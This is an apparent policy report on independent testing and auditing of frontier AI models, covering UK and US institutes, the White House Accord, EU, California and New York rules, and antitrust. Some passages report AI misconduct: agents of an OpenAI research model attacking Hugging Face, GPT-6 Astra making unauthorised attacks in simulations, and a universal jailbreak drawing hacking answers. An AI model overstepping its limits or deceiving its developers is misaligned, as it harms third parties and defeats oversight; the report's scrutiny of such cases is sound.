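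In six hours of expert work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many different requests. It produced forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify that the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model without that verification.

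OpenAI disclosed this itself, in a few lines near the end of a long technical document, and said it "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards". It also reported that the final configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak confirmed in other outside testers' attacks on the safeguards.

Blocking known attacks offers limited reassurance because it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one. OpenAI's wording also doesn't make clear whether AISI's attack was among those it blocked.

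Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should make that decision alone. He accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that monitoring and bans add protection. OpenAI's account supports his complaint about verification. Rerunning a known attack is much faster than inventing one, so one more day with a working copy would probably have allowed a basic check. An agreement could require the company to wait for that check or announce prominently that no outsider had done it.

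OpenAI said it had tested the safeguards of its next model, GPT-5.6, more intensively than those of any earlier release. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 hours of AI chip time. That search may well have found more weaknesses than AISI could have, but OpenAI ran it and judged the results itself.

### Testing by consent

AISI had no power to delay GPT-5.5. It "is not a regulator" (techUK, 2024) and describes its work as a supplementary layer of oversight. In 2024, it said the science was too young for its tests to certify that a model is safe. Refusing to be tested might embarrass a company, which gives AISI some influence, but a company that agrees can still choose which version AISI tests and in which week.

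The US government has shown that it can stop a release, but by other means. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services would get the models, a risk that depends largely on who the customers are and that testing a model can't assess.

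Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reports that both companies restricted new models later in June during a government security review. The executive order calls participation voluntary, but a company that has just seen a rival's models shut down may not feel free to refuse.

### Changing mandates

An institute's mission can change with the government. The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The US center has changed much more. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and dropped him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

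In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about these reports. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models the voluntary reviews cover, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The White House settled the rules for these reviews in August but hadn't published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

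Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) then relayed a report that three senior officials would leave the center to work under the same two White House officials. In November AP reported that staff were already informally answering to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

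Both could happen. The pause on publication matters more to people outside the government than who supervises the staff, because a hospital choosing a model learns nothing from a test whose results stay secret.

A partner abroad can sometimes publish instead. In July, AISI released a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading American models at hacking. Washington probably found that result easy to approve, so a joint report on a weakness in an American model would be a better test of the arrangement.

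### Closeness to industry

A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but like any other evaluator it needs access to unreleased models. CAISI is officially the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. AISI has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and has published research with Anthropic.

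These ties haven't stopped AISI from publishing unfavorable findings. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unauthorized attacks on software that other programs depend on, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Outsiders still can't tell what AISI has chosen not to publish. A yearly count of models tested, reports published and reports withheld would show how much it withholds without revealing any company's secrets.

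### Who decides what among the shared bodies

Several groups try to get testers or developers to work in the same way. None of them can force a developer to admit anyone.

| Body | Who belongs | What it decides | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Public institutes from nine countries and the EU | Joint guidance on how to test | Each government funds its own institute |
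| AI Evaluator Forum | Twelve evaluation organizations | Minimum terms for evaluators, such as AEF-1 | The members rely on donors and, in some cases, developers' fees |
| AVERI | Nobody; it is a single nonprofit | Its own proposals for audit standards | Donors |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers; Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it | Recommendations for its members, and how they share information about threats | The member companies |

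The network of institutes began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide explains how to choose tests, bring out a model's full abilities, keep logs, and make results comparable.

Results from different institutes are hard to compare if the institutes set different limits on how much text a model can process. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 on hacking, it allowed up to 50 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt on the shorter tasks and 100 million on the simulated networks. Performance was still rising at those limits. An institute with a lower limit would have measured weaker performance from the same model, and a reader might have concluded that one of the institutes had made a mistake.

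The AI Evaluator Forum and the Frontier Model Forum have similar names but nearly opposite interests. The AI Evaluator Forum writes conditions for developers to accept, while the Frontier Model Forum's guidance lets each developer choose when and how deeply outsiders look. If a company says an assessment followed "industry standards", it matters which forum wrote them.

### What competition law forbids

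The simplest way to stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones would be for all of them to agree to the same audits, but competition law limits such agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by their effects on competition. The EU and the UK have similar bans.

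| If developers agreed to | The likely legal position |
| --- | --- |
| Share known jailbreaks and ways to block them | Usually lawful, if they don't also discuss prices or release plans |
| Support a common audit standard that anyone can use | Usually lawful, if it doesn't shut out rivals |
| Hold back all new models until auditors finish | Risky, because it limits what customers can buy |
| Refuse to work with a particular evaluator | Risky, because it may be an illegal boycott |
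| Pay auditors no more than a set fee | Almost certainly illegal price-fixing |

A good motive doesn't excuse an agreement that violates antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a society's argument that its ban on price competition among members was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts could also reject a safety argument from developers that jointly delayed releasing their models. Developers might also argue that an audit standard helps customers compare products, which courts do consider.

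Companies can also use safety standards as a pretext for excluding a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipe in its code. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to them. A standard that only the richest AI companies could afford to meet would raise the same suspicion.

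Official approval doesn't automatically protect companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their scheme and tolerated it. So the voluntary pact that six developers signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't by itself make every later agreement between them lawful.

Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by having outsiders write the standard and then each deciding separately whether to adopt it. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. An industry levy to pay for audits would be safer if an independent administrator negotiated the fees. Nothing in competition law stops a company from deciding on its own to give an auditor access, so legal caution is a weak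 reason for having no auditor.

### Helping independent researchers

Institutes can give independent researchers money that doesn't come directly from the companies they study. AISI's Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million. An earlier AISI program offered up to £200,000 per project. Some of the money may still come from industry, since Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the Alignment Project's original backers. A critic of Anthropic's Claude therefore has reason to ask who chooses the grant recipients.

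People without a grant can use shared tools. AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running tests, and a playbook that AISI says individual researchers and organizations can use. A student who runs her study in Inspect can give the code to another team, which can then repeat the study without working out her setup.

Brokered access would help more, but the existing example mainly serves developers. Under an agreement announced by Scale AI, a company that tests models, the US institute helps write the tests and Scale runs them. The developer chooses whether to share the results with the institute, so it can withhold a bad score.

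An institute could do something similar for researchers. Someone studying medical advice in Swahili could submit her questions, and the institute could run them on a helpful-only model it already has and send her the scores, with any dangerous answers removed. The developer would have screened only the institute's staff. An institute could also help the researcher whose string of nonsense words breaks three companies' models, by testing the string on all three and passing on the report without her name. Developers would have to agree to both arrangements, and the institute would need staff to run other people's tests.

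### Crowding them out

An institute can also leave independent researchers worse off. It competes with them for the few people who know how to test these models and for the few days to test before a release. Its grants draw people toward its own priorities. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that the US administration treats model safety as a national security matter, which overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

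A developer might also use a government test as a reason to refuse access to everyone else. Conversely, evaluators hired by companies could reduce the role of government testing. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn pointed out to AP that the administration is encouraging companies to hire their own evaluators, and asked "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?"

There is little direct evidence of how much government institutes crowd out independent researchers. In 2026, developers seem to be the main cause of the shortage of access, and AISI's grants and free software have probably helped more researchers than its hiring has hurt. Crowding out is a greater risk when an institute tests in secret, because it uses experts' time without adding to what other researchers know. A researcher who hears that the government has already tested a model can ask which version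 it tested, whether the company has changed the model since, and where the results are.

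## Turning voluntary access into a legal duty

Almost all outside access to models in 2026 depended on a company's consent. METR worked inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and the UK institute tests whatever version a developer sends. A law changes this only if it requires companies to give access and heavily penalizes refusal. Most of the new promises and laws do neither, as the table shows. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

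| | Who must give access | To whom | To what | Who picks the examiner | What becomes public | If the company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Nobody by law; six companies promised to | An "external auditor or evaluator" | Whatever is needed to assess the company's own controls | The company | Nothing | No penalty |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | The model and its source code | The Commission | Nothing automatically | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
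| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it and have the most advanced models | Independent outside evaluators | "Appropriate" access | The company | Evaluators' findings, if they choose to publish | It must show in some other way that it obeys the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | – | – | – | Safety policies, and how far outsiders were involved in risk assessments | Outside testing is optional |
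| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | – | Safety policies | Outside testing is optional |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors, if the company wants an audit | Whatever the two agree | The company | A register of auditors | The audit is optional |

### The White House Accord

The Accord of September 29, 2026 describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behavior, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider makes an independent assessment, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding national security agreements with companies for the US government, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signers only "believe" each company "should" have these layers. They use "will"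 only when they promise to meet regularly and write standards. The ending is a little firmer than Martin suggests, because the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced these:

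- By December 31, 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor, and announces a plan and timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is keeping the Accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI have probably met the auditor deadline with their autumn agreements, so it matters mostly for Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and receive its first report in 2028 without breaking its commitment.

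The auditor also has a narrow task, which is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company designed a filter to block chemical weapons requests only in English, and the filter reliably did so, the auditor could report that it worked as intended. Each company sets its own internal standards, so two clean reports might mean quite different things. Business Standard notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method.

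The results can stay private, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Representative Ro Khanna wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). That would help even if the public never saw the reports, because an official would learn of a bad result at the same time as the company.

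President Biden obtained similar promises in 2023. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, said officials knew then that pledges wouldn't be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump later revoked the order. Sanger also writes that the new Accord commits companies to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle, but the quoted text commits them only to working with an outsider, who need not work on site or have the right to go public.

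### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated breaking a public promise as deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled by accepting an order about its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so a company that broke the Accord would probably get an order before any fine.

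The FTC would have a good case if a company announced that it had hired an independent auditor when it hadn't, or misreported what the auditor found. The Accord says it should build "trust with customers and the public", so a company would struggle to argue that customers weren't supposed to rely on it. A case about a lenient auditor would be much weaker, because the Accord doesn't say what makes an auditor independent or an assessment adequate. A company that promised to "aim to" hold a board meeting hasn't necessarily lied if the meeting doesn't happen.

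Such a case would fit the agency's priorities. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation of several AI companies, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he promises strict enforcement of existing law. But he is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the December dates, so he would be judging companies on promises he had helped arrange. If he decides not to enforce this law, nobody else can, since private citizens can't sue under it.

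The investigation could affect evaluators too. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary critical of the companies, says the FTC plans to demand testimony from METR as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such testimony might reveal facts that METR's contracts kept private, but it might also make employees more careful about what they tell the next evaluator.

### What the European Union can demand

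Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission examine a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. The Commission may do so to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the company's documents don't provide enough information, or to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline.

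In the example of a model that supposedly refuses 99% of chemical weapons requests, the Commission could first ask for the test records. If those were incomplete, it could have its own chemists test the model. A company with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of €600 million if it refused either request. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

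But the Commission doesn't have to examine every model, or any model before its release. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission had no right to examine the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had built that model only for internal use. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The attack reached the real world, but OpenAI never planned for the test to leave its own systems, so it might not count as real-world testing.

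Routine examination comes from a separate document. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but doesn't say that outsiders must take part. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds this in its safety chapter. Signers must have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions:

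- The model is at least as safe as another that has already met the Code's requirements, judged risk by risk.
- The company looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company applies both exceptions itself, at least at first. The second will be easy to use while there are so few auditors.

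The Code's rules for models already on the market are stronger. Signers must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate, through lawsuits or account bans, against evaluators who meet conditions on user data, public safety and responsible disclosure. Except in unusual cases, they can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms give researchers who are granted access much of the protection in the 2024 safe harbor proposal. The company still chooses who gets access, but it must publish its criteria.

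The word "appropriate" leaves the depth of access open. Charnock and colleagues explain that it can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they match these to their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. The weakness of tying the duty to best practice is that companies largely determine that practice. If they all gave evaluators four days, that could become the standard.

Industry lobbied against anything more definite. One objection, filed in the German Bundestag's lobby register, was that a draft's terms on time, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond "still-evolving norms". They did, but a rule that only repeated the norms would have changed nothing. When the Code came out, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign remain subject to the Act, and the Commission can still examine their models.

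### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report how much they involved outside evaluators in their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that involved none can comply by reporting that. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025)).

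The law defines those incidents narrowly. They are:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

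The Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger a mandatory report, as Goyal and colleagues point out. More than a thousand agents had attacked another company, but nobody was hurt. Only the fourth category might have applied. The exception for tests might not have excused OpenAI, because ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception of the company. But an official would have had to show that the behavior raised the risk of a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 requires. A law meant to give early warning should also cover near misses like this one.

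New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report incidents. They must report within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An early draft required an annual outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

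In September 2026, California became the first state to regulate the auditors themselves. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the two laws:

- AB 1405 creates a register. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law without being on it. Auditors can't check their own earlier work, or take a job where a business interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. They can't use staff who were responsible for the subject at the audited company in the past 12 months.
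- SB 813 creates a higher, optional status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors who show the state that they have the expertise. They must report each year on their methods and funding.

Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and the laws might not cover much of the current evaluation work. An evaluator who tests whether a model can build a weapon isn't necessarily checking compliance with a California law, so Accenture could probably work inside Anthropic without meeting the rule on business interests.

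SB 813 does give companies a small reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version (text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026) would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the legislators were right to drop the presumption.

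California did pass one audit requirement that month. SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state does not require outside audits of models capable of hacking into a bank.

California may start requiring outside audits. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill that included mandatory audits, but on November 18, 2026 he released recommendations from four experts that would revive that requirement. Companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment, to standards set by the state (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other proposals. The state would license auditors,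 shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 48 hours, and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

The last of these would do the most for independence. The proposed surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing service seems unwise because it would give the state a financial interest in expensive audits. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7.

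### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, and none was law in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the least demanding in one respect, since the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would probably secure access more reliably than a fine, because a company that kept examiners out could not sell its model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make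 developers liable when their models unintentionally harm outsiders. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, about the time between the UK institute's first joint pre-release tests and the Hugging Face attack.

Any of these could fail if the regulator is too small. In June 2026 the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed federal framework built on a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI couldn't have blocked a release, and the developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. How well the requirement worked would therefore have depended on CAISI's staffing, which its small budget limits. Under an approval system like Schiff's, a slow regulator would delay the release instead, giving companies a reason to lobby for a bigger budget for the regulator.

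### Requiring access now or waiting

The main argument for a legal duty is that it would apply to careful and careless companies alike, so the careful ones would no longer bear costs that their rivals avoid. METR had to offer companies a silent exit, letting them leave unnoticed, because taking part was voluntary, and a legal duty would end this arrangement. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it supports mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a statement calling for independent evaluations.

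A legal duty to get an audit doesn't by itself stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. If companies still choose and pay their auditors, the law mostly increases demand for lenient ones. Assigning auditors to companies would solve this, which is why the California panel's suggestion to do so matters more than the mandate it belongs to.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the California bills because national and international standards are still developing and a separate state regime could add to the confusion. That is a fair argument against 50 different state rulebooks but a weaker one against having any rules, because standards for examining frontier models develop mostly through practice.

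There is better evidence that an audit law can become a formality. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit of bias. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may have been exempt, or may have decided they were, because employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers them. The EU Code's two exceptions leave similar discretion.

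Ferguson worries that large companies will use safety rules as a "moat" against competitors, and AI Central argues that writing the Accord into law would create one, because the signers already have the required teams. A duty limited to the few most capable models would avoid most of this problem. The developers of those models can easily afford a yearly audit, even at AAL-2.

Auditors are scarce and the tests are immature. These are serious objections to a law that requires companies to pass an audit, because nobody can yet certify that a model is safe, and a certificate would mislead people. They are much weaker objections to one that requires companies to admit examiners, hand over logs, give examiners at least 20 business days and let them publish, because examiners can still report that the methods weren't good enough to reach a conclusion. A sensible law would start now by requiring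 access to a handful of models, and add pass marks only when the science supports them.

### Buying and insuring

Governments can also require audits of the AI systems they buy. Cloud companies that want to sell to US federal agencies generally need an assessment by an accredited outside firm under the FedRAMP program. An agency buying a chatbot could similarly require an audit report, the evaluator's access terms and a redaction statement. Companies can choose not to sell to the government, so legislators may find this easier to accept than regulation. The False Claims Act also adds a penalty that the Accord lacks, since a company that knowingly lies to get a federal contract can owe three times the government's losses.

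Under FedRAMP, the seller usually hires and pays the assessor, which is a familiar weakness. An agency could choose the assessor itself and add the cost to the contract. But procurement covers only what the government buys, so it wouldn't have covered OpenAI's internal research model unless the contract required OpenAI to explain how it controls all its models.

Insurers would want audits if they had to pay for harm that an audit might have caught. US law requires owners of nuclear power plants to carry private liability insurance, and the insurers send engineers to inspect the plants. Legislators could require frontier developers to carry liability insurance too, but insurers would have little reason to inspect if nobody could win a claim against a developer. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act draft would therefore do more to encourage inspections than any instruction to insurers. SB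 813 gives insurers a small incentive to want audits, since an audit could now help a company defend a lawsuit in California.

Insurance works best for accidents that are common enough to price, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Insurers have no past claims to help them price the risk of a model helping someone start an epidemic. Governments have the most reason to send their own examiners in cases like this.
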